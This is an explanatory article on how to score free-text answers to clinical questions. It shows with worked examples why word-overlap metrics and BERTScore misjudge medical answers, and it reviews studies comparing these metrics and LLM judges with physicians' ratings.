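# Scoring free-text clinical answers: why word-overlap metrics fail and how well entailment tests and LLM judges replace them

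## What it means to score a free-text clinical answer

Scoring a free-text clinical answer means deciding whether a reply to a medical question, written in the answerer's own words, is correct. Developers and hospitals compare large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by their scores on fixed question sets called benchmarks. A medical benchmark can hold thousands of questions, and physicians cannot read every answer from every new model, so researchers use automatic scorers. These usually compare a candidate answer, written by the model under test (the generator), with a reference answer, which an expert wrote or approved.

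### From multiple choice to open questions

For years most medical benchmarks avoided scoring free text by using multiple-choice questions. MedQA draws its questions from the United States licensing examination and MedMCQA from Indian entrance examinations, and in both a program only has to check a letter. The best models now have little room left to improve on MedQA. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the best scored 94.7% on MedQA, against 87.0% for human experts. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) also describe some of these benchmarks as close to saturation, and add that a model that changes its answer after a small change to the input is unreliable whatever its score.

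Some of those marks come from the options themselves. The researchers behind *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* invented an organ, the Glianorex, and had LLMs write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it. Models averaged 64% on the questions and physicians 27%. Nobody could have studied the organ, so the models must have relied largely on cues in the wording and on test-taking strategy. (LLMs also wrote the questions, which may have suited other LLMs.)

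The most quoted measurement of the effect comes from *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), which *Scientific Reports* published that November as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*. The study paired multiple-choice questions with free-response versions and gave both to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B-instruct. Without the options, the models' performance fell by an average of 39.43% in absolute terms (percentage points), and human performance fell by 22.29%. The team then hid the question text. The models still scored 6.70% above chance on average from the options alone, but their free-response scores dropped to nearly zero.

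The gap persists in newer models. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options from 2,576 questions and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the replies. Mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest without options, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports averages of 76.9% with options and 57.0% without for seven models asked to make diagnoses.

Missing knowledge does not explain all of this drop. People find free recall harder than recognition too, as the human decline in the Singh study shows. Some questions also have more than one correct answer once the options are removed. One MedMCQA item reads "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" and its key is CRISPR. A model that answers "TALENs", another gene-editing tool, is correct but does not match the key. Finally, the open-ended score depends on the scorer. Checking a letter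 adds almost no error, but a scorer that reads prose can be too strict or too lenient, and its mistakes affect the reported result.

Word overlap with the reference answer is an unreliable sign that a free-text answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave their raters examples, including a question about which vitamin matters for blood clotting, with "vitamin K" as the sample answer. "Phylloquinone", a chemical name for the vitamin, is correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general, even though it shares a word with the sample. In their benchmark, MedQADE, physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to questions on which no tested model had reproduced the reference word for word. An exact-match scorer, which gives credit only for an identical string, would have failed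 all of those answers.

### Equivalence, correctness and quality

A free-text clinical answer can be "right" in three senses. It is semantically equivalent to the reference answer if it preserves the reference's medically relevant meaning. It is medically correct if it is true and sufficiently complete, whether or not it matches the reference. Its overall quality is broader and includes clarity, safety, length and which information comes first. A scorer built for one of these can do badly on the others.

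The most careful definition of equivalence comes from general question answering. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for accepting a candidate answer in place of a reference. The candidate must contain at least the same relevant information, and it must not add anything misleading or excessively superfluous. Relevance depends on the question and its context. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question is which types of teachers are retiring, but not when the question is about schools.

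A candidate answer matches the reference if a reader who accepts the candidate must also accept the reference. The reverse is not required, so a candidate can improve on the reference and still get full credit, whereas any added fact would break the match under a two-way definition. When asked what acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, one system added the use of immunosuppressive medication to the reference's "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted the longer answer. If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" alone would fail because it leaves out a cause.

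*Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM-written consultation templates, which list the information a specialist wants from a referring doctor, with 145 templates by Stanford experts. The scorer, OpenAI's o3 with a prompt, treated "TSH" as equivalent to "thyroid function tests", although TSH (thyroid-stimulating hormone) is one blood test and thyroid function tests are a panel that usually includes TSH and free T4, a hormone made by the thyroid.

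Under two-way sameness, this pair does not match, because a doctor who has the TSH result does not have the full panel. Under the one-way definition, someone must first decide whether free T4 is relevant. For a routine check it often is not, because TSH is the usual first test, so the candidate passes. If the specialist suspects a failing pituitary gland, however, TSH can look normal while the thyroid hormone is low, and omitting free T4 could hide the disease. If the reference is "TSH" and the candidate is the full panel, the candidate passes because the panel includes TSH. McCoy's scorer used a looser, practical standard and checked whether the generated item satisfied the information request behind the expert's item. That standard is sensible for a referral form but would be a poor one for an examination question about which tests make up the panel.

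*CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts its rules for how much detail an answer needs from quiz competitions. If the question is who discovered penicillin and the reference answer is "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming", then "Alexander Fleming" is enough, but "18 feet" is not acceptable for a giraffe's height when the reference is "16–20 feet". Extra detail is acceptable if it is true. That condition is hard to apply to medical answers, because a scorer that compares two short texts often cannot check an added fact. In a small experiment, Bulian's team noticed that their own trained scorer generally accepted more specific answers, although a generative model may have made up the detail.

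Medical correctness differs from equivalence to the reference when the reference is wrong, outdated or only one of several good answers. To find such cases, Nananukul and Kejriwal had another LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, judge the answer key without seeing any model's answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined each objection. This reviewer upheld objections to 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, and to none of 60 questions that every model had solved. Of the 65 keys, 18 looked wrong, one looked outdated, and 46 were ambiguous or had an equally defensible alternative. Clinicians have yet to check these verdicts. Removing all 125 flagged questions from the wider audit raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the ranking, so faulty keys affect scores more than the order of the models. On a single question, a scorer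 that checks only equivalence fails a physician-approved answer that contradicts a wrong key and passes one that repeats the key's error.

Philipp's team chose correctness as the target. Their physicians used the reference answer only as guidance and rated each candidate answer on its medical accuracy and completeness. This avoids the problem of a bad answer key, but it requires raters who know the medicine, whereas raters judging equivalence can rely on the reference.

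An answer can contain every required element and still be poor. In McCoy's study, o3's templates covered 92.2% of the experts' items, the best result of six models, but were 2.58 times as long as the originals. Their coverage fell to 60.4% when they were cut to the original length by keeping the items that another model ranked most important. Kimi K2's coverage fell from 78.2% to 69.5% when its templates were cut the same way. A busy specialist might prefer Kimi K2's templates, but a score based only on item-by-item equivalence would not reflect that. To judge this kind of quality, researchers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or an LLM checks one by one.

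### How experts rate answers, and why they disagree

Researchers test an automatic scorer by comparing it with human ratings, and the form of those ratings affects the result. The simplest form is a binary label. Bulian's raters answered up to four yes-or-no questions in sequence, beginning with whether the candidate was a completely different answer, and the researchers reduced the replies to "equivalent" or "not equivalent". The instructions avoided the word "equivalence" because people interpret it in different ways. An earlier, shorter question, whether one answer could be used in place of the other, had often confused raters.

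A three-point scale can include a middle category. In McCoy, three physicians rated 94.1% of the scorer's matches as full, 4.6% as partial (a clinically significant difference) and 1.3% as mistaken. The scorer agreed with the physicians 98.7% of the time if partial matches count as acceptable, and between 91% and 98% of the time, depending on the reviewer, if they don't. Philipp's scale also has three labels, but the third is "abstain", for raters who lack the expertise to judge, rather than a middle grade. Physicians abstained more on harder questions.

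Several ratings of the same answer then have to be combined into one. Philipp's team had ten physicians rate 200 questions and two physicians rate each of the other 3,600, with five candidate answers per question. The physicians worked without discussion, and a simple majority decided. Among the 18,000 answers with only two ratings, 2,770 (about 15%) had no majority. The tenth physician's vote settled most of them, but 374 of all 19,000 answers never reached a consensus, and the team excluded them from the comparisons that needed one. The excluded answers are few, but they are probably among the hardest to judge, for a machine as much as for a physician.

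Most of the disagreement these studies describe is about how specific an answer must be. McCoy's partial matches included a template that requested "all imaging results" where the specialist had wanted an MRI. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 verdicts for Nananukul and Kejriwal called only one borderline, because the candidate had named DNA damage in general and the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. Physicians also differ in what they know, and a short question may leave out the detail that would decide the answer, as the thyroid example does. Physicians can therefore disagree without being careless, and an automatic scorer cannot agree fully with raters who disagree among themselves.

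### Measuring agreement

Suppose physicians have marked 100 candidate answers and found 30 of them equivalent to the reference. An LLM judge, meaning an LLM that scores another system's answers, marks the same 100. Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the physicians'. (Papers also use "accuracy" for the benchmark score of the system that generated the answers.) Its sensitivity is the share of the 30 equivalent answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of the other 70 that it rejects. Its precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are equivalent.

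A judge that always says "no" matches the physicians on 70 answers, so it has 70% accuracy despite finding no equivalent answers. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which 5% of notes document a condition and a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every positive case. The table compares the always-"no" judge with two hypothetical judges that assess the answers.

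| Judge | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 70% | 0% | 100% | undefined | 0 |
| Judge A | 31 (24 rightly) | 87% | 80% | 90% | 77% | 0.69 |
| Judge B | 43 (30 rightly) | 87% | 100% | 81% | 70% | 0.72 |

Judges A and B have the same accuracy, but Judge A rejects six good answers and accepts seven bad ones, while Judge B accepts every good answer and thirteen bad ones.

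Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement after removing the part expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each rater says "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians say "no" 70% of the time and the idle judge always does, so their chance agreement is 70%. Their observed agreement is also 70%, so the judge's kappa is 0. For Judge A, chance agreement is 0.31 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.70 = 0.576, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.69. Philipp's physicians, compared two at a time, agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612.

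Kappa tends to fall when one label is rare, even if raters agree often. Philipp's physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only 13.6% of the time, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was slightly lower for the small model, at 0.618 against 0.656. Nearly all of the small model's answers were wrong, so chance agreement was high and each disagreement lowered kappa more. Kappas from two sets of answers are therefore not directly comparable when the share of correct answers differs, and a careful study reports raw agreement as well.

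Graded marks, such as one to five, need other statistics. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. Neither requires the scores to match. If a physician gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though they disagree on every answer. The intraclass correlation coefficient is, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. In the form that counts a constant offset as disagreement, it is 0.67 for these three answers. A scorer with a high correlation and a low intraclass coefficient may still put answers in the right order, but its marks cannot replace a physician's.

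## What word-overlap metrics compute, and where clinical language defeats them

Word-overlap metrics count how many words, or runs of words, a candidate answer shares with the reference answer. Each is a short formula, so anyone can work out by hand how it scores a given pair of answers and find the clinical differences it misses before running a study.

Take a question about the first treatment for an adult with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The reference answer is "Give intramuscular epinephrine immediately", and three models reply:

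- A: "Inject adrenaline into the thigh muscle right away"
- B: "Give intravenous epinephrine immediately"
- C: "Give intramuscular epinephrine 0.5 mg immediately, then lay the patient flat and call for help"

A and C are correct. "Adrenaline" is another name for epinephrine, "intramuscular" means into a muscle, and the outer thigh is the usual site. C adds a standard adult dose and two sensible next steps. B gives the wrong route: epinephrine injected into a vein can set off a dangerous heart rhythm, so doctors reserve it for closely monitored patients. (All the counts below ignore capitals and punctuation.)

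### Exact match and token F1

Exact match scores an answer 1 if its text is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so A, B and C all score 0.

Token F1 gives partial credit. A token is a unit of text, here a word. Precision is the number of shared tokens divided by the length of the candidate, recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

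F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

B shares three of its four words with the four-word reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. C contains all four reference words, which gives a recall of 1, but it is fifteen words long, so its precision is 4/15 and its F1 is 0.42. A shares no words with the reference and scores 0, so B, the only dangerous answer, has the highest F1.

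An F1 score of 0.6 also doesn't mean that an answer is twice as correct as one scoring 0.3. Bulian and colleagues found that raters had accepted a sizeable share of answers at every level of F1 above zero. Their examples show errors in both directions. "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", a different statement about computational complexity, while "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", the same length. The second problem would arise in clinical scoring whenever one text gives a dose as 0.5 mg and the other as 500 micrograms.

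### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation. It uses n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and has three steps.

The first step is to compute a clipped precision for each n, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with each n-gram in the reference matching at most once. If the reference contains "epinephrine" once, the candidate "epinephrine epinephrine epinephrine epinephrine" has a one-word precision of 1/4 instead of the perfect score it would get without clipping.

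The second step takes the geometric mean of these precisions, which for one- and two-word sequences is √(p₁ × p₂). A's mean is 0. In B, three of four words and one of three pairs ("epinephrine immediately") match, so its mean is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.50. In C, four of fifteen words and two of fourteen pairs match, so its mean is √(4/15 × 2/14), or about 0.20.

The last step is a brevity penalty. Precision does not fall when a candidate leaves something out, so a very short answer could otherwise score too well. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, the penalty multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c) whenever c is smaller than r. "Intramuscular epinephrine" has perfect precision on both counts, but its two words against four cut the score to exp(−1), or 0.37. That is still nearly double C's score, because BLEU makes no allowance for a candidate that has good reason to be longer than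 the reference.

BLEU normally uses sequences of up to four words. None of the three answers shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so the usual version gives all of them 0. This matters less in machine translation because BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, as *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains. When each clinical answer is scored on its own, the scorer has to use shorter sequences or a smoothed version of the formula.

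### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score automatic summaries. It originally emphasized recall, because a summary should cover what the reference summary covers. ROUGE-N is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the reference.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the candidate gives precision (P), and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall (R). The two combine as

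ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

where a larger β puts more weight on recall, and β = 1 gives the ordinary F1.

| Answer | Token F1 | BLEU (one- and two-word) | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, other words) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (wrong route) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| C (correct, fuller) | 0.42 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

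Recall ranks C above B, but F1 reverses the order, so a published ROUGE score means little unless the paper states which of the two it reports. ROUGE-L also depends on word order, so the harmless rearrangement "Immediately give intramuscular epinephrine" scores 0.75, the same as an answer with the wrong route.

*Efficient and accurate medical AI*, a paper on medical question answering, justifies using ROUGE-L by arguing that recall measures how much of the clinically important information an answer retains. That argument holds for C, but "Do not give intramuscular epinephrine immediately" also has a recall of 1.00, because it contains every word of the reference in the right order. The paper's formula also includes precision, so it still penalizes fuller answers.

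These metrics remain in use. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) audited thirteen studies of medical models that handle both images and text and found BLEU or ROUGE in four, though thirteen selected studies cannot give a rate for the whole field. *MedRECT* (2025), a benchmark in which models find and correct errors in clinical texts, rates the corrections by averaging ROUGE-1 with two learned similarity scores. Word overlap is poorly suited to this task because, if the right correction changes one drug name in a sentence, a wrong correction can share every other word with it.

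### Where the count goes wrong

Medicine has several names for most things, and A fails because its names differ from those in the reference. Abbreviations cause the same problem. Any emergency doctor would accept "IM adrenaline now", but it scores 0. METEOR, a metric from 2005, is meant to reduce this problem by also matching word stems, synonyms from a list and phrases from a paraphrase table. It can credit "adrenaline" if its list pairs the word with "epinephrine". It would also need an entry pairing "into the thigh muscle" with "intramuscular", and someone would have to maintain such lists for every specialty and language.

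Differences in detail are harder to see in the scores because every word counts equally. If the reference is "Give intramuscular epinephrine immediately," then "Give epinephrine immediately," which leaves out the route, and "Intramuscular epinephrine immediately," which leaves out only the verb, both have an F1 of 0.86. A clinician would call the first answer incomplete but hardly notice the omission in the second.

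Correct additions lower precision, as C shows, and longer additions lower it more. If a candidate contains every word of the reference and is k times as long, its precision is 1/k and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2/(1 + k). An answer nine times as long as the reference therefore cannot have an F1 above 0.20, even if everything in it is correct.

Answers of that length are common. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, tested eight Chinese models on doctor–patient dialogues. On one dataset, MedDG, the models' replies were two to nine times as long as the doctors' reference replies. The table compares three of the models, with ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

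| Model | Average length of reply (doctors: 23.7) | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (Qwen) | 50.0 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 17.4 |
| PLPF (Qwen) | 149.2 | 7.5 | 36.9 | 10.3 |
| Baichuan2-Chat | 214.2 | 4.4 | 34.2 | 6.8 |

SFT (Qwen) has the lowest recall of the three models and the highest F1. PLPF (Qwen), which was trained further to follow a doctor's order of questions, has the highest recall but a much lower F1. The team found a strong negative correlation between answer length and the precision-based scores, and abandoned BLEU and ROUGE as measures of quality. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. However, the formula predicts the same pattern for any model that explains its answer when the reference is a short phrase.

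The most dangerous failures come from changes of a word or two. "Do not give intramuscular epinephrine immediately" has an F1 of 0.80 and a two-word BLEU of 0.63, so it outscores all three original candidates on both measures despite being the opposite of the right advice. Adding a dose to the reference does not help much. If the reference is "Give 0.5 mg intramuscular epinephrine immediately", a candidate that gives ten times the dose, 5 mg, still matches five of the six words and scores 0.83.

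In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of this kind for radiology reports. Working with clinicians, they listed the aspects of a report that matter for care, such as the side, size and severity of a finding, and illustrated each with one rewrite that contains a serious error and one that makes a harmless change. The table gives the token F1 of eight of these rewrites, with hyphenated terms counted as one word.

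| Aspect | Reference | Rewrite | Clinical effect | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Multiple chronic appearing left-sided rib fractures | Multiple chronic appearing right rib fractures | Serious | 0.83 |
| Location | New left retrocardiac opacity | New opacity behind the heart on the left side | Harmless | 0.46 |
| Size or distance | Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula | Irregularly marginated 8-cm mass in the lingula | Serious | 0.86 |
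| Size or distance | ET tube within 1 cm of the carina | ET tube within 0.9 cm of the carina | Harmless | 0.88 |
| Change over time | Pulmonary edema has improved | Pulmonary edema has worsened | Serious | 0.75 |
| Change over time | No interval change in pleural effusion | Pleural effusion is essentially unchanged | Harmless | 0.36 |
| Negation | No evidence of pneumothorax | Pneumothorax is present | Serious | 0.29 |
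| Negation | No pleural effusion is seen | There is no definite pleural effusion | Harmless | 0.73 |

For location and change over time, the serious error scores about twice as high as the harmless rewording. For size, the two score almost the same. Changing a tumour in the lingula (part of the left lung) from 3 cm to 8 cm lowers the score about as much as moving a breathing tube by a millimetre. The harmless change scores clearly higher only in the negation pair, and that is because of how the error is phrased. If the erroneous version had only dropped the "No", leaving "Evidence of pneumothorax" (air around the lung), its F1 would be 0.86.

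### What more reference answers can repair

One remedy is to write several reference answers and keep the best score. Adding "Inject adrenaline into the thigh muscle now" as a second reference raises A's score from 0 to 0.80, just above B's, which stays at 0.75.

The new reference also raises the scores of wrong answers that resemble it. "Inject adrenaline into the vein now" shares no word with the first reference and scores 0 against it, but it scores 0.77 against the second. Extra references fix failures caused by vocabulary, to the extent that their writers can foresee the wording, but not those caused by a wrong route, side or dose, because every new correct sentence is worded almost the same as some wrong ones.

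Bulian and colleagues measured how much additional reference answers raise scores on short answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored three older question-answering systems by token F1, first against one reference per question and then against all the available ones, three on average. Each system's score rose by about 7.5 points but remained 1.8 to 2.5 points below the accuracy that human raters gave it. Clinical answers are usually longer and can be worded in more ways, so three references would probably cover a smaller share of the acceptable answers, and each reference takes a physician time to write.

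### BERTScore

Embedding metrics are meant to solve the vocabulary problem by comparing the meanings of words instead of their spelling. The best known is BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues named after BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They show why it is needed with an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference.

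BERTScore first runs the candidate and the reference through a language model, which turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A word's vector depends on its context, so "cold" gets different vectors in "cold extremities" and "a common cold."

It then compares every token of the reference with every token of the candidate by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Each reference token keeps only its best match in the candidate, and the average of these best matches is the recall. Each candidate token likewise keeps its best match in the reference, and that average is the precision. The final score is the F1 of the two:

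Recall = average over reference tokens of (highest cosine with any candidate token)

Precision = average over candidate tokens of (highest cosine with any reference token)

One of two optional refinements gives more weight to rare words, which tend to carry more of the meaning. The other spreads out the scores, which in practice fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences, used the pairs' average score b as a baseline, and rescaled each raw score s to (s − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.84 would become 0.20. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change how systems rank.

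BERTScore can credit A because BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. Words that fit the same gaps, as "adrenaline" and "epinephrine" nearly always do, therefore acquire similar vectors. *StethoLM* (2026), a study of a model that answers questions about heart and lung sounds, uses BERTScore for this reason, and gives "basilar crepitations" and "crackles at the lung bases" as two descriptions of one finding that the metric should score as similar. Some equivalent pairs still score low. In *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) report a BERTScore of only 0.43 for "the NFL" against "National Football League", although human raters called it definitely correct. Clinical abbreviations such as "MI" for myocardial infarction may also score low.

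Embedding similarity gives credit to opposites as well as synonyms, because both appear in similar contexts. "Intramuscular" and "intravenous" can both fill the blank in "give … epinephrine", and the same is true of pairs like "left" and "right" or "improved" and "worsened". Suppose the cosine between "intramuscular" and "intravenous" is 0.80, and the three words B shares with the reference match at 1. B then scores (1 + 0.80 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.95. A can outscore B only if its paraphrases match the reference words at an average above 0.95, which is unlikely for pairs like "right away" and "immediately". Real cosines differ somewhat because changing a word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours, but the averaging works the same way.

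Negation lowers the score only slightly, for a related reason. In "Do not give intramuscular epinephrine immediately", every reference word still has a close match, so recall stays close to 1. Only precision drops, because "do" and "not" have no close match in the reference. If each of them matched at 0.50, precision would be 0.83 and the final score 0.91. One "not" in a fifty-word answer would lower precision by about 1%.

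Researchers have tested this on general text. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews an experiment in which BERTScore and a related metric gave high similarity scores to twenty sentence pairs that included negated versions. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports that translations with a single error that distorted the sentiment still had an average BERTScore of 0.85, and attributes this to antonyms being close together in the vector space.

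In the most direct clinical test, *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to reference reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. Some edits were meant to preserve the diagnosis, such as replacing words with synonyms. Others changed it by reversing a negation, naming the wrong spinal level (L2–L3 for L4–L5) or swapping in the wrong disease term. They report that fluent text can score highly despite diagnostic errors, and that standard text metrics routinely fail to penalise a finding placed at the wrong level, an error that could lead a surgeon to look at the wrong disc.

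Some of the edits may be mislabeled. The team gives "disc protrusion" for "disc bulge" as an example of a harmless synonym, but spine specialists commonly treat a protrusion as a form of herniation and a bulge as something milder. The team also counts "narrowing" for "stenosis" as a harmful swap, although stenosis means narrowing. A metric may therefore be right to penalize the first swap or to accept the second. The edits to negation and spinal level do not have this problem.

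The scores in the same study fell within a narrow range. With the default type of scan, reports from ChatGPT-5.0 got a BERTScore of 91.1 out of 100, and those from MAIRA-2, a model its makers had not tuned for MRI, got 89.7. Their ROUGE-L scores were 11.6 and 7.5.

*MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Models did this once with the correct source studies and once with versions whose findings the researchers had negated. Across six set-ups, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, the average BERTScore was 0.835 to 0.855 with the correct studies and 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated ones. In four of the six it was slightly higher with the negated studies, though the differences were no larger than the statistical noise. A model that ignored the negated findings and answered from memory would deserve its high score,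 so the averages mix such answers with ones that followed the false evidence. However, *MedMeta* describes the resulting conclusions as false, and a score that barely changes when the evidence is negated cannot measure accuracy.

Learned similarity metrics are generally weak on numbers. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that a version of BERTScore built on a sentence-similarity model disagreed with human labels on dates and amounts. So did a separate trained model, which scored "11" against "eleven" at 0.09 and the same pair in reverse order at 0.89. BERTScore also does not always improve on word overlap. When Bulian's team classified short answers as equivalent or not, using a cut-off tuned for each metric, token F1 agreed with the raters on 82.9% of answers and BERTScore on 70.9%. Both results come from general questions and models several years old, and a newer or medically trained embedding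 model might do better. BERTScore would still average over tokens, though, so one decisive word would count for little in a long answer.

### What calculation leaves open

A worked example shows that a word-overlap metric can fail, but not how often it does, because anyone who knows the formula can construct an answer that defeats it. How often such answers occur depends on the models and the questions. Word overlap may separate right answers from wrong ones quite well when the questions ask for the name of a drug and most wrong answers name a different one. It may be close to useless when the questions ask for a management plan and the models are good enough that their remaining errors are mostly wrong doses or missing contraindications.

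A metric can also misjudge many individual answers and still rank models correctly, if its errors affect all the models equally. In Bulian's data, exact match understated the accuracy of the three systems by 7 to 12 points but ranked them in the same order as the human raters did. It also put the gap between the top two at 1.2 points, compared with 0.1 in the human ratings. To learn whether a metric still ranks models correctly on clinical text, researchers have to score answers written by models and compare those scores with physicians' ratings of the same answers.

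## Comparisons of metric scores with physicians' ratings

In most medical studies, word-overlap metrics have correlations of 0 to 0.4 with physicians' ratings. The correlations are higher for consultation notes, partly because of how researchers obtained the reference notes.

### MORQA

In *MORQA* (2025), Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues gathered 16,041 expert judgments of answers to open medical questions in English and Chinese. DermaVQA, on skin problems, and WoundcareVQA, on wounds, exist in both languages and pair a patient's question with photographs. LiveQA, in English only, contains questions that the public sent to the US National Institutes of Health. MedDialog, in Chinese only, contains online exchanges between patients and doctors. Reference answers can be very short. One DermaVQA patient's problem had only got worse after a spray and then a corn ointment, and the doctor's whole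 answer was "Consider plantar wart."

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers for three of the four sets. The answers and ratings for the fourth, LiveQA, came from a 2017 contest. Two dermatologists rated the English skin answers, and a surgeon and an emergency physician rated the English wound answers. These physicians gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for overall quality and for several narrower qualities, such as factual accuracy. They could see the references but were free to disagree with them. One person, who had trained at a Chinese medical school but was not practicing, rated how consistent each Chinese answer was with the references.

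The team then computed Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations for each scorer, and the table gives the average of the three. Kendall's compares how many pairs of answers two raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of a text. The last three rows are LLM judges, which received the question, the references and a three-step scale.

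| Scorer | Skin, English | Wounds, English | LiveQA, English | Skin, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese | MedDialog, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| BLEU (a variant) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
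| BLEURT | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-L never exceeds 0.20. The three judges beat it on every set, but their highest score is only 0.43. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would score. Not every LLM is a good judge. Prometheus 2, a small open model trained specifically to grade text, scored between 0.08 and 0.26, below BERTScore on all six sets.

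Yim and colleagues also measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a scorer agrees with the expert on which of two systems gave the better answer, or on a tie. The LLM judges' lead looks much larger by this measure. On LiveQA, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 65% of pairs and BERTScore on only 29%, although their correlations are nearly equal. The gap is probably due to ties. Experts and LLM judges choose among a few marks, so they often give two answers the same one, whereas a continuous score rarely does. The team counted differences below 0.05 as ties, but this seems to have caught few. The clearest sign is in the ratings of writing style for the Chinese wound answers, where the older metrics matched the expert on 1% to 2% of pairs and the LLM judges on 49% to 62%, yet no scorer had a correlation above 0.09. This would happen if the expert had rated almost every pair a tie. Pairwise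 accuracy therefore probably understates how well the older metrics order answers that do differ in quality.

The judges' advantage also depends on which quality the physicians rated. On the English wound answers, the correlation with factual accuracy was 0.08 for ROUGE-L, 0.15 for BERTScore and 0.32 to 0.35 for the three judges. On the completeness of the English skin answers, BERTScore reached 0.29 and the judges only 0.17 to 0.23. The older metrics seem better at measuring how much an answer covers than whether it is true, though BERTScore did as well as GPT-4o on the factual accuracy of the skin answers, where both correlations were 0.32.

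### Where the older metrics keep up

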